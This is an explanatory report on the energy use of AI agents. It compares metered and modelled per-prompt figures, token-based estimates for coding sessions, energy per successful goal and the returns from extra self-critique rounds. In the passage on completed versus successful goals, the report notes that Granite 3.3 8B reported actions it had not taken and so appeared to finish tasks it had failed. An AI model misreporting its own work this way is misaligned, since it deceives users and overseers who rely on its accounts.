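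Even working counters can give misleading readings. *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026) points out that the counter for a whole processor already includes the energy used by its cores, so adding the core counter would count that energy twice. Counters also overflow and restart from zero, which the software has to correct for.

With an agent, the experimenter must also decide when to start and stop measuring. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran coding and data-analysis agents on A100 servers and recorded two energy totals. One covered only the model calls. The other covered everything from when the model was ready until the task ended, including tools and waiting. They excluded their own final check of the answer, and also model loading, since a working server loads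 the model once for many tasks.

Measuring the energy of the whole task instead of only the model calls can change how two systems compare. On one database task, Abkin and colleagues compared two compressed versions of a model, one storing its weights in about 4 bits and the other in about 8. The ratio between the two versions' energy use changed by 6% when the measurement covered the whole task.

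### Which equipment counts

The measurement boundary is the equipment whose electricity a figure includes. For the bug-fixing agent from the previous section, the researchers metered the chips, the processors and the whole server at once, so their measurements show how much the boundary matters.

| What the figure includes | Energy per bug |
|---|---|
| Graphics chips, minus their draw while waiting | 375 Wh |
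| Graphics chips | 464 Wh |
| Graphics chips and processors | 660 Wh |
| The whole server | 830 Wh |
| The whole server and 13% for the building | 938 Wh |

The other rows follow from the 830 Wh and the average power of each part. All five figures are for the same run, but the largest is two and a half times the smallest.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* found that meters on the graphics chips missed 41 to 45% of the server's energy use across the three workloads it tested. With the coding agent, the processors drew 333 W, the fans drew an estimated 133 W, and power conversion lost about 100 W. The missed share will differ on other machines. It was raised here because the server had two large processors for only two graphics chips.

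The 13% in the last row is facility overhead, mainly cooling and power conversion in the building. Operators express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy of the whole data centre divided by the energy of its computing equipment. Google's data centres average 1.09. The table uses 1.13, the median of the published values that Bahi found.

Idle power is harder to account for, because researchers correct for it in opposite directions. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used CodeCarbon, a program that tracks the electricity use of other software, in a mode that estimates only the extra power a run causes. This leaves out the server's idle power, which is substantial for a machine with eight H100 chips. Leaving it out is reasonable if the server would have been on anyway, but a company that keeps a server running only for its agents should count it.

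Google goes the other way and adds energy for machines that stand in reserve. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the servers behind the Gemini app at their power supplies. They put the median text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh, made up of:

- 0.14 Wh for the AI chips
- 0.06 Wh for processors and memory
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines
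- 0.02 Wh for facility overhead

They also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh for the same median prompt, to match the way most benchmarks work. It includes only the AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Across all of Google's data centres, the chips used 0.14 Wh on average. Counting only the chips therefore lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and counting only the most efficient data centres lowers it further to 0.10 Wh.

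Bahi adjusts chip-only figures by multiplying them by 1.72, the ratio of 0.24 to 0.14 before rounding. Applying this factor to Google's 0.10 Wh gives 0.17 Wh, well short of 0.24 Wh, because the factor accounts for the missing equipment but cannot correct for servers that were busier than average.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the "median prompt" is the average energy per prompt for one model. Google worked out this average for each model behind the app, ranked the models, and took the one that served the middle prompt. A small number of very long prompts to other models could therefore use a great deal of energy without changing the figure.

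Carbon figures also depend on what the measurement includes. Elsworth and colleagues put the median prompt at 0.033 grams of CO2 equivalent, with 0.023 grams from electricity and 0.010 grams mostly from manufacturing the hardware (embodied carbon). Including embodied carbon means spreading the emissions from making a machine over its working life and giving each task a share.

The electricity part uses 94 grams per kWh, a "market-based" figure that credits Google for the clean energy it buys. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams per kWh. At that intensity, the electricity for the same prompt would cause 0.083 grams of emissions, more than three times as much, and the hardware's share of the total would fall from about 30% to about 11%.

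Hardly any other estimates include this much. Of the 132 estimates in TokWatt that give an energy value, 127 include the AI chips and 112 include the rest of the server. Only one fully includes the energy used by idle machines, and none includes manufacturing. Five were published with no explanation of what they cover, including the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for an average ChatGPT query.

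### Modelling a commercial service

Someone who cannot meter a service can estimate how powerful its servers are and how fast they write. The best-documented model of this kind comes from Microsoft. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, use a formula that comes down to:

energy per answer = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ output tokens per second

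If a server with eight H100 chips draws 7,140 W, 70% of its maximum, and generates 2,300 tokens per second across all users, each token takes 3.1 joules. A 300-token answer then takes 931 joules, or about 1,120 joules (0.31 Wh) with a PUE of 1.2.

The inputs are uncertain, so the Microsoft team drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. They took the writing speeds from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded servers. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per answer, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

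The team mainly objects that many widely quoted figures from earlier work assume conditions no large service would accept, such as handling one request at a time. They calculate that these figures overstate energy by a factor of 4 to 20. One benchmark measured the equivalent of 1.01 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, while the team estimates 0.09 Wh. The International Energy Agency estimated about 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, another open model, compared with the team's estimate of 0.06 Wh.

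All the authors work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but the objection is sound. It is consistent with the large effect of batching described in the previous section, and Google's measured figure of 0.24 Wh is close to their result.

The objection concerns chat queries, though. When the median output is 5,000 tokens instead of 300, the same model's estimate rises to 3.91 Wh, about thirteen times as much. In the version published in *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues say that long reasoning and agentic queries increase energy use more than tenfold because the language model writes more tokens and the server can handle fewer requests at once.

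Even this probably understates the energy of a coding agent. The main analysis assumes 500 input tokens and scales energy with output alone. In the everyday coding logs described earlier, the median call had about 119,000 tokens of stored history, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. The formula would estimate about 0.2 Wh for that call, the same as for a short chat answer. The Microsoft team says that its study excludes tool calls and long-context handling, and that prompts of around 100,000 tokens would need substantially more energy.

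### Multiplying tokens by an energy factor

Coding agents log how many tokens each call reads and writes. Anyone who knew the energy used per token could calculate the energy of a run from that log. Companies do not publish the energy per token, so researchers derive it from an estimate for a whole prompt.

AgentDecarbonizer, the carbon-saving system introduced in the opening section, shows how. Yan and colleagues began with an earlier study's figure of 33.8 Wh for a long, difficult prompt to GPT-5, with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. One equation cannot give two unknowns, so they added an assumption: an output token takes six times the energy of an input token. Writing e for the energy of an input token:

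33.8 = 10,000e + 1,500 × 6e = 19,000e

That gives 0.00178 Wh per input token and 0.01067 Wh per output token. For cached input tokens, they used a tenth of the input figure, 0.000178 Wh.

Both ratios are OpenAI's price ratios, as mentioned earlier, and prices also reflect profit margins, competition and the cost of buying the chips. The cached-input ratio matters most for agents. Here is what the factors give for the median coding call above, with other values for that one ratio:

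| Energy of a cached token, relative to new input | Energy of the call |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6 Wh |
| 10% | 25 Wh |
| 25% | 57 Wh |

At 10%, about 85% of the estimated energy comes from cached input. The ratio between output and input matters less. Raising it from 6 to 15 lowers the estimate from 25 to about 17 Wh.

Some apparent findings follow directly from the assumption. Yan and colleagues report that caching cut the carbon emissions of their agent tasks by 80.7%. In those tasks, 99.1% of tokens were input, and 94.6% of the input was cached. Applying the formula and the two price ratios to those shares also gives 80.7%, so the reported saving was calculated from real token counts, and nobody measured the energy saved.

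A fixed factor for cached tokens is also wrong in principle, because rereading the same cached history takes more energy when the answer is longer.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used the same method with a different starting point. Couch is a software developer who often runs two or three Claude Code sessions at once. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would use 40 Wh for a prompt of about 100,000 tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, which led to these factors:

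| Energy per million tokens | Couch | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 390 Wh | 1,780 Wh |
| Output | 1,950 Wh | 10,670 Wh |
| Cached input | 39 Wh | 178 Wh |

The median coding call uses about 5 Wh by Couch's factors and 25 Wh by the other set. Both sets are based on prices and start from an unmetered estimate, so there is no good reason to trust one much more than the other.

Couch's median session had 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, which comes to 41 Wh. A median working day came to 1,300 Wh. Couch calls these estimates "napkin math" and doubts the price ratios, citing an analysis in which an output token took about 15 times as much computation as an input token.

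If all of Anthropic's customers used as much energy per dollar as Couch, revenue of $10 billion a year would imply about 85 megawatts for answering requests. Josh You of Epoch AI had independently estimated more than 80 megawatts. This rough check makes a tenfold or larger error in Couch's estimate unlikely, but a twofold or threefold error would be easy to miss.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate from eight weeks of heavy Claude Code use, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). The 1,138 typed prompts in the logs led to more than 14,000 model calls, which used 3.2 billion tokens. Hausfather's central estimate is 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt and 3.0 kWh per day. The daily estimate ranges from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh, mainly because Hausfather assumed that a cached token uses anywhere from 1 to 25% of the energy of a new input token.

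In those logs, rereading stored context made up 96% of the tokens, new input about 3.6% and output about 0.4%. Rereading could account for anything from a minor part of an agent's energy to most of it, depending on how much energy a cached token takes compared with a new input token. With Couch's factors, its share would be about 60%. If a cached token took only 1% of the energy of a new one, the share would be about 13%, and at 25% it would be about 79%.

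Tokens are easy to overcount. Claude Code writes several log lines for a single response and repeats the full token count on each, so adding up the lines gives about 2.2 times the true total.

### Comparing the figures

The next table sets out the main estimates. "Modelled" means calculated from the power and speed of servers.

| Source | Task | Energy | Method | Includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | Metered | Server, idle machines, building |
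| Oviedo and colleagues | Chat answer | 0.31 Wh | Modelled | Server, building |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Answer of about 5,000 tokens | 3.91 Wh | Modelled | Server, building |
| Kim and colleagues | Chat answer, 70B model | 2.55 Wh | Metered | Graphics chips only |
| Kim and colleagues | Agent answering a question, 70B model | 158 to 348 Wh | Metered | Graphics chips only |
| Couch | Median Claude Code session | 41 Wh | Token factors | As in Epoch AI's estimate |
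| The Climate Brink | One prompt to Claude Code | 150 Wh | Token factors | Data-centre electricity |
| Bahi | Chat answer | 0.34 Wh | Median of published estimates | Server, building |
| Bahi | One delegated coding task | 150 Wh | One published estimate | Server, building |

In the best-known comparison, Kim and colleagues at KAIST found that agents used 62 to 136.5 times as much energy as a chat answer. Both figures come from Llama 3.1 70B, the lower with LATS and the higher with Reflexion. The tests, described earlier, ran this 2024 model without batching and with each agent at its most accurate settings.

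Their absolute figures are much too high for a modern commercial service. A chat answer from Llama 3.1 70B used 2.55 Wh in their tests but uses about 0.09 Wh in the Microsoft model. That is 28 times less, even though the Microsoft figure includes the energy used by the whole server and the building. Newer chips and lower numerical precision explain part of the gap, and batching probably explains most of the rest.

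Batching lowers the energy use of both agents and chats, so it does not necessarily lower the ratio between them. It could even increase the ratio, since fewer agents than chats fit in a batch. Less exhaustive settings would reduce it. The figure of 136.5 is good evidence that loops can use around a hundred times as much energy as an answer, but we can infer little from it about any particular product.

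Reports that repeat the number tend to leave out those conditions. *Advanced AI uses 136.5 times more electricity than standard chatbots, study warns* (Lee, 2026), an article in *The Korea Times*, describes 348 Wh as the average for a complex request to an agent, but that is the highest of the four agent figures in the study. The agent that used 348 Wh answered 67% of the questions correctly, fewer than the small-model LATS agent in the opening section, which used about a fifteenth as much energy.

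The two figures of 150 Wh in the table come from the same source, because Bahi's value for a delegated coding task is based entirely on Hausfather's logs. TokWatt also lists 321 Wh for a coding session, the midpoint between Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 600 Wh. Bahi describes these as the least certain values in the database, since they reflect two people's habits and depend on the unknown energy use of cached tokens.

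Couch's and Hausfather's energy estimates are closer per token than per session. Hausfather's median session processed around ten million tokens, about 17 times as many as Couch's. Per million tokens, the estimates are 69 Wh for Couch's session and 53 Wh for Hausfather's eight weeks. This is only weak confirmation, because Hausfather used three sets of energy factors, one of which was Couch's and another of which was also derived from prices.

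On current evidence, a substantial coding request uses tens to hundreds of watt-hours, roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much as a chat answer. The estimate can't be more exact until a company that runs these agents publishes metered figures.

Energy figures should also be dated, because the energy used per prompt can change quickly. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Better models account for a factor of 23, and fuller use of the machines for a factor of 1.4.

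### From one person to a billion

A few watt-hours mean little to one household, but the conversion to a national scale is simple. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, they use 24 gigawatt-hours a day between them. Spread over 24 hours, that is an average of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In general:

average power in gigawatts = Wh per person per day ÷ 24, for a billion people

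Twenty chat answers a day at 0.34 Wh each use 6.8 Wh, which for a billion people is an average draw of 0.28 gigawatts. One coding task a day at 150 Wh brings the same billion people to 6.3 gigawatts. Bahi also calculates a heavier case, in which each person's twenty chat answers and ten delegated tasks a day add up to 63 gigawatts. That is close to the 64.5 gigawatts that all the world's data centres are projected to draw on average in 2026. The heavier case is an illustration rather than a forecast, because a billion people will not be delegating ten coding tasks a day any time soon.

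Multiplying a typical energy figure by the number of uses can give a total that is too high or too low. At 0.34 Wh each, a billion chat answers a day need about 14 megawatts. The Microsoft team gets about 30 megawatts for the same number of queries. They add 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, and they sum over all answer lengths, so long answers raise the average well above the median. If a tenth of the queries have long outputs, the team's total more than doubles.

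Kim and colleagues divided ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users by seven to get 71.4 million daily users, which is right only if each person visits on one day a week. If each daily user made one Reflexion query a day with the 70B model, the queries would require a gigawatt of power. The number of users is probably too low and the energy per query too high, but these errors may not cancel out.

Oviedo and colleagues think that better models, serving software and hardware could together cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. But total energy use is the energy per step multiplied by the number of steps per task and the number of tasks, and making each step more efficient encourages people to use more steps and give agents more tasks. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the growth in use outweighs the saving.

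Suppose a person replaces twenty chat answers a day with ten delegated coding tasks. At today's figures, their daily energy use rises from 6.8 to 1,500 Wh. If every step then becomes twenty times as efficient, the coding tasks still use 75 Wh a day, eleven times what the chat answers had used.

The Microsoft team accepts that rebound can happen but expects efficiency to restrain the growth, as it has in the past. In 1999, the internet was forecast to use half of the US electricity supply by 2010, but the actual share used by data centres peaked at around 2%. That error is a good reason to distrust steep projections, but it is weaker evidence about agents, because their energy per request is rising a hundredfold while the number of requests also grows.

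Hausfather is less hopeful, because AI's electricity use has grown even though Nvidia's data-centre chips can now do about 150 times as much computation per joule as in 2016. The research firm Gartner expects the world's data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 447 in 2025. Those totals cover every kind of computing, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from agents.

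## Energy per successful result

The figures so far give energy per token, call or task, whether or not the answer was right. An agent that fails and tries again can use several times as much energy as one that succeeds at once, but its energy per call or token may be the same. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides all the energy an agent uses by the number of correct results it delivers.

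In one set of experiments, a goal took three attempts, which used about 160, 167 and 159 joules, or 487 joules in total. The attempts made about 21 model calls, so the average was about 23 joules per call. That average would have been almost the same if the first attempt had succeeded, even though reaching the goal would have taken only about 160 joules.

An agent loop can use much more energy per correct answer with almost no change in energy per token, even when nothing fails. Qwen3 30B, an open model, solved one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in two ways. In a single call, it wrote 130 tokens and used 142 joules. As an agent, it wrote 778 tokens, consisting of a plan, two solutions and a final answer, and used 853 joules. The agent used six times the energy for the same correct answer, although energy per token rose only from 1.09 to 1.10 joules.

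### Submitted, completed and successful goals

A goal here is one task that a user submits, and its energy covers every attempt at it. Panigrahy and colleagues divide the same total in three ways:

energy per submitted goal = total energy ÷ goals submitted

energy per completed goal = total energy ÷ goals completed

energy per successful goal = total energy ÷ goals achieved

The agent completes a goal when it finishes and returns an output. It achieves the goal only if the output also passes a check, such as a comparison with the known answer. The three figures can be far apart, as they were when Mistral 7B, a small open model, attempted 50 GSM8K problems:

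| | Agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 752.7 kJ | 38.5 kJ |
| Problems completed | 33 | 50 |
| Problems solved | 10 | 21 |
| Energy per submitted goal | 15.1 kJ | 0.77 kJ |
| Energy per completed goal | 22.8 kJ | 0.77 kJ |
| Energy per successful goal | 75.3 kJ | 1.83 kJ |

The agent used about 20 times as much energy per problem submitted as the single call, and 41 times as much per problem solved. It spent about 74% of its energy on problems it never finished and only 6% on problems it solved. It often gave its calculator a phrase, such as "the cost per night", instead of a number.

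Energy per completed goal is misleading when a model finishes without doing the work. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, Granite 3.3 8B ran to the end on all 60 goals but achieved none of them. It used 1,860 joules per completed goal, the second lowest of the four models, so it looked like the second-best choice by that measure. In the six runs the researchers checked by hand, Granite had either written its tool calls as ordinary text or reported actions it had not taken. Its energy per successful goal is undefined because it had no successes.

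Counting successes also widens the gap between Reflexion and LATS, the two agents compared in the opening section. Reflexion used 1.8 times as much energy as LATS per question, but 3.8 times as much per correct answer (109 Wh against 28.5 Wh).

### When an agent beats a single call

To decide whether a task needs an agent at all, Panigrahy and colleagues compare the agent with one call to the same model. The call gets the same prompt but no tools, plan or second attempt. They name the ratio the Orchestration Overhead Index:

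index = agent's energy per successful goal ÷ single call's energy per successful goal

An index below 1 means that the agent uses less energy per success. Energy per successful goal equals energy per submitted goal divided by the success rate. If the agent uses R times as much energy per submitted goal as the single call, then:

index = R × single call's success rate ÷ agent's success rate

The index is therefore below 1 only when:

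agent's success rate > R × single call's success rate

If an agent uses ten times the energy of a single call, it must solve more than ten times as many goals to use less energy per successful result. When a single call solves 5% of the goals, the agent must solve more than 50%. When a single call solves 10%, the agent would have to solve more than 100%, so it can use less energy per success only on goals where a single call fails more than 90% of the time. This limit depends on how much energy the agent uses relative to a single call, so improving the agent's accuracy does not change it.

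### Results from 11,621 goals

The current version of the study covers 11,621 goals, 8 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and an Intel machine, Nvidia's GB10 and an Apple M4. The agent plans its steps and can use tools on some goals. It restarts up to five times after an error or a timeout, but never after a wrong answer. The researchers ran one goal at a time and subtracted the machine's idle power.

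Across 45 comparisons, the index ranged from 0.04 to 51.21. It exceeded 1 in 41 of them and fell below 1 in the other four. This selection covers most of the range:

| Task and model | Single call solved | Agent solved | Energy ratio per submitted goal | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, Mistral 7B | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Hard reasoning question, Qwen3 30B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
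| Factual question, TinyLlama 1B | 21 of 150 | 28 of 149 | 5.05 | 3.76 |
| School mathematics, Qwen3 30B | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen3 30B | 42 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 17.5 | 15.6 |
| Short programs, Qwen3 30B | 48 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 20.3 | 27.1 |
| Geography question, Qwen3 30B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 51.2 | 51.2 |

The agent so often used more energy per success than a single call because the single call already worked well enough. In 40 of the 41 comparisons, the agent would have used more energy per success even if it had solved every goal. The exception was TinyLlama's factual question, which a single call answered correctly 14% of the time. The agent used 5.05 times the energy, so it needed a success rate above 70.7% to use less energy per success, but it succeeded only 19% of the time.

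Few people would use an agent for some of these goals. A single call answered the geography question in a fifth of a second using 16 joules, while the agent used 840 joules. The index of 51 is a good reason not to run every request through an agent, but it is a poor estimate of the overhead agents add on work that suits them.

All four wins came from one calculation that the agent passed to a calculator. With Mistral 7B, the agent used a third of the single call's energy, because the calculator did work that the model would otherwise have written out at length, usually wrongly. With Qwen3 30B, the agent used 43% more energy than the single call but solved the problem in all 30 attempts, while the single call never did. Because the single call had no successes to divide by, the researchers used the highest success rate still plausible after 30 failures, about 12%, which puts the index at 0.17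 or less. Three of the four wins rest on upper limits of this kind. The wins convincingly demonstrate the break-even rule, but we cannot infer from one calculation how often agents win in practice.

Six of the 41 losses come from Llama 3.3 70B on a remote service, where the researchers could meter only the computer that sent the requests. The agent processed 4 to 24 times as many tokens per success as the single call did, so metering the service would probably have raised the index. The 41 also include only comparisons in which both methods succeeded at least ten times, which excludes the goals on which a single call usually fails. Panigrahy and colleagues tested the effect of this rule by including comparisons with as few as one success for each method. This added nine comparisons, all with an index above 1, though the lowest was only 1.02.

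### Choosing a model by its successes

The model that uses the least energy per submitted goal often isn't the one that uses the least per successful goal. Panigrahy and colleagues ranked models on the GB10 in 14 settings, and the top model differed between the two measures in six. TinyLlama 1B used the least energy per submitted goal in eight of the 12 settings that included it, but the least per successful goal in only two of those eight. Qwen3 30B used the least per successful goal in the other six.

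On a question with several steps, for example, a call to TinyLlama used 67 joules and a call to Qwen3 used 233. But TinyLlama was right only twice in 60 tries, so each correct answer took about 2,010 joules, compared with 233 for Qwen3, which was right every time. Five of the six changes held even when the researchers assumed the highest plausible success rate for TinyLlama and the lowest for Qwen3.

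A larger model does not necessarily use more energy per success. On six fixed questions, single calls to Qwen3, which has 30 billion parameters, used 26 to 88% less energy per success than single calls to Mistral 7B. Qwen3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the saving may not come from this design alone, because the two models' weights also differed in precision.

### The energy of a failed attempt

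Panigrahy and colleagues measured the energy used by retries by forcing an agent running Mistral 7B to time out once or twice before it could finish. On reasoning goals, each failed attempt added 0.91 to 1.08 times the energy of a goal that succeeded on the first attempt. An arithmetic question took 5 calls and 2,072 joules without failures. With two forced failures, it took an average of 14 calls and 5,468 joules, although energy per call fell from 414 to 391 joules.

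Timeouts increased energy use more for goals that normally took one short tool call. The failed call used energy until it timed out, after 39 seconds on average. For the calculation goal, each added attempt used about 1,113 joules, over four times the 261 joules used when the goal succeeded at once. With two forced failures, the average rose to 2,265 joules.

A rough energy budget for retries is therefore the energy of one attempt times the number of attempts allowed, with timeouts counted separately. The experiment used only ten goals of each type and forced the failures. An agent that gives up after its first call would waste much less energy. The results also don't show whether a retry is worthwhile, because that depends on how often the next attempt succeeds.

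### The same idea in money

Economists of AI had already proposed a similar measure in dollars. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem:

cost of pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds one time in four, a correct answer costs 8 cents on average. This assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misreads a question once may misread it every time. Energy per successful goal doesn't rely on this assumption, because it is calculated from the attempts the agent actually made.

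The two measures also treat impossible problems differently. Suppose a model uses 100 joules on each of two problems, always solving the first and never the second. Its energy per successful goal is 200 joules, which looks reasonable, but its cost of pass is finite for the first problem and infinite for the second.

Erol and colleagues handle the infinite case by letting a human expert take over whenever that is cheaper. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, an attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost 52 cents and one by GPT-4o about a cent. Human experts would charge up to about $20 per problem. Including expert fees, the average cost of a correct answer was $2.85 using o1 and $14.01 using GPT-4o, because o1 left far fewer problems for the experts. Panigrahy and colleagues' measure has no such fallback, so an expensive system gets no extra credit for solving problems that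 a cheap one cannot.

Extra computation by the same model rarely lowered the cost of pass. Self-refinement reduced the lowest available cost of pass on two of six benchmarks, by 25% and 7%, but not on any of the mathematics benchmarks. Majority voting, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, did not reduce it on any of the six. The models were from 2024, and the result could differ for models that are better at finding their own mistakes.

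Companies selling AI have taken up the idea too. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age*, written by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues that a model with cheaper tokens may need more attempts or more human review. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reports that the proposed measure, cost per successful task, includes retries. OpenAI has an interest in discouraging customers from comparing token prices, but the energy measurements support the same argument.

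### What the ratio leaves out

Energy per successful goal is only as reliable as the test for success. For summaries, plans and other open text, Panigrahy and colleagues checked features such as length and required terms, but not accuracy. Numbers and facts are easier to check. In an audit of 31 answers to the six fixed questions, people agreed with the automatic check on 28.

Random guessing can score well even when answers are checked perfectly. Erol and colleagues had a small model guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its cost of pass was about $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real model with experts as a fallback. Energy per correct answer has the same flaw: a program that uses one joule to guess among four options needs an average of four joules per correct answer. But three in four of its answers are wrong, and a user who could tell which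 ones were right wouldn't need the program. A stricter standard, such as requiring several correct answers in a row, removes most of the guesser's advantage.

The ratio also counts a wrong answer only as wasted energy. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, instead add up the cost of computation, a price for each error and a price for delay. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason at length became the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. If each minute of waiting cost $10, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake.

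The exam questions in the table show how counting the energy used because of errors can change the decision. The agent solved 47 of 50 questions and the single call solved 42, but the agent used 3,448 more joules per question. Each additional correct answer therefore took about 34,500 joules (9.6 Wh), the energy a 30-watt laptop uses in 19 minutes. If a wrong answer leads to an extra half hour of work on that laptop, the agent saves energy overall despite its index of 15.6. A difference of five questions could easily be due to chance, so this example only illustrates the method.

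The measure also gives no partial credit, so a report with one wrong figure counts the same as an empty page. It ignores the value of the task too, so a correct one-word label counts as much as a correct engineering drawing. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) fixes this second problem. It measured the energy agents used on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and valued each success at the time a human expert had taken, multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. It still gave no partial credit, since an output that an AI judge rated worse than the expert's was valued at zero.

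Their results show why the option with the highest value per megajoule is not always the best choice. With one attempt per task, the open model GLM 5.2 used 0.43 megajoules (119 Wh) and produced work worth $74.19 on average. With four attempts, it used 1.76 megajoules (489 Wh) and produced $93.42. After subtracting the cost of running the model, value per megajoule fell from $168.10 to $48.60, but the three extra attempts added about $13 of net value per task for another 370 Wh.

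Someone with a fixed supply of electricity and many tasks should make one attempt at each, but may reasonably make four if there is only one important task. The calculation overstates the energy that retries need, because it counts all four attempts even when the first succeeds. However, it also leaves out the work of finding a good output, because it counts a success whenever any of the four is good enough.

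The largest gap in the evidence on the overhead index is the work people most need agents for. A single call cannot search a project's files, edit them and run the tests, so the index does not apply to that work, although researchers can still compare two agents that do it by their energy per successful goal. Most of Panigrahy and colleagues' comparisons used models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and short questions. In the forced-failure tests, a reasoning goal took three to seven calls when nothing went wrong, far fewer than coding agents make on SWE-bench. Wrong answers also never triggered a retry, so the experiments cannot show how many more goals the agent would have achieved with a good critic.

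## What extra rounds of self-critique buy for their energy

Extra rounds of self-critique usually raise the energy used per correct answer, even when they improve accuracy. In most experiments, the first one or two rounds help a weak model considerably, but later rounds use energy and add few correct answers. Critique works best when it draws on new information, such as a test result, or when mistakes are easy to spot.

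### From one call to five

The clearest test of extra rounds comes from the research group of the insurer AXA. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with one to five calls per problem on two sets of 100 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The first call solved the problem, the second criticised the solution, and each later call checked and revised it. Each call included all the earlier replies, and the researchers marked only the final answer. The model had to make all its calls even if it declared its answer correct. For comparison, the larger GPT-4.1 answered each problem in one call.

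| Model and calls | Easier set: solved | Energy per problem | Energy per correct answer | Harder set: solved | Energy per problem | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 1 call | 44% | 0.22 Wh | 0.50 Wh | 17% | 0.26 Wh | 1.53 Wh |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 2 calls | 52% | 0.44 Wh | 0.85 Wh | 29% | 0.51 Wh | 1.76 Wh |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 3 calls | 59% | 0.62 Wh | 1.05 Wh | 32% | 0.73 Wh | 2.28 Wh |
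| GPT-4.1-mini, 4 calls | 55% | 0.83 Wh | 1.51 Wh | 33% | 0.98 Wh | 2.97 Wh |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 5 calls | 57% | 1.04 Wh | 1.82 Wh | 33% | 1.22 Wh | 3.70 Wh |
| GPT-4.1, 1 call | 60% | 0.97 Wh | 1.62 Wh | 33% | 1.15 Wh | 3.48 Wh |

A single call to the small model uses the least energy per correct answer on both sets, but it also solves the smallest share of the problems. Given 62 Wh and an unlimited supply of the easier problems, the model could attempt about 280 with one call each and solve about 124. With three calls each, it could attempt 100 and solve 59.

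Someone with only 100 problems may still prefer three calls per problem, which would solve 59 of them, to one call, which would solve 44. The 15 extra answers take about 2.7 Wh each, more than five times the average per solved problem with one call. That may still be worthwhile, since a person who has to redo a problem by hand will probably use more electricity.

The results give no reason to make a fourth or fifth call. The gain from one call to three is too large to be due to chance on either set. The fall from 59% to 55% at the fourth call could easily be chance, since that call made 12 correct answers wrong and corrected 8 wrong ones. Each further call still added at least 0.2 Wh. On the harder set, most of the benefit came from the second call, which solved 12 more problems for 25 Wh, while the third solved 3 more for 22 Wh.

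Three calls to the small model also roughly matched one call to GPT-4.1, while using about a third less energy and costing about a quarter less. The energy comparison is less certain than the accuracy figures because Ruf and colleagues did not measure energy use. They estimated it by multiplying output tokens by an assumed energy per token, which was 4.6 times as high for GPT-4.1 as for the small model. Dividing their energy estimates by the assumed energy per token gives about 1,290 output tokens for the small model's three calls and about 440 for GPT-4.1's single call. The small model therefore uses less energy only if a GPT-4.1 token takes more than 2.9 times as much energy as a small-model token.

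The estimate also understates the extra energy used by later rounds because it leaves out input tokens, which rose from 22% of all tokens with one call to 73% with five. If an input token took a tenth of the energy of an output token, five calls would use about 5.8 times as much energy as one, rather than the 4.7 times estimated from output alone.

### Three models on the same bugs

In a second study, Ruf and colleagues gave three models the first 50 bugs of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The models worked as agents that could edit files, run code and take up to 500 steps. For each model, the researchers excluded bugs whose runs failed to complete, so the totals differ slightly.

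| Model | Bugs fixed | Steps per bug | Estimated energy per bug | Energy per fixed bug | Output tokens per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 of 48 | 54 | 2.3 Wh | 9.2 Wh | 19,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 of 45 | 24 | 41.7 Wh | 60.5 Wh | 9,000 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 39 of 48 | 39 | 29.2 Wh | 35.9 Wh | 14,800 |

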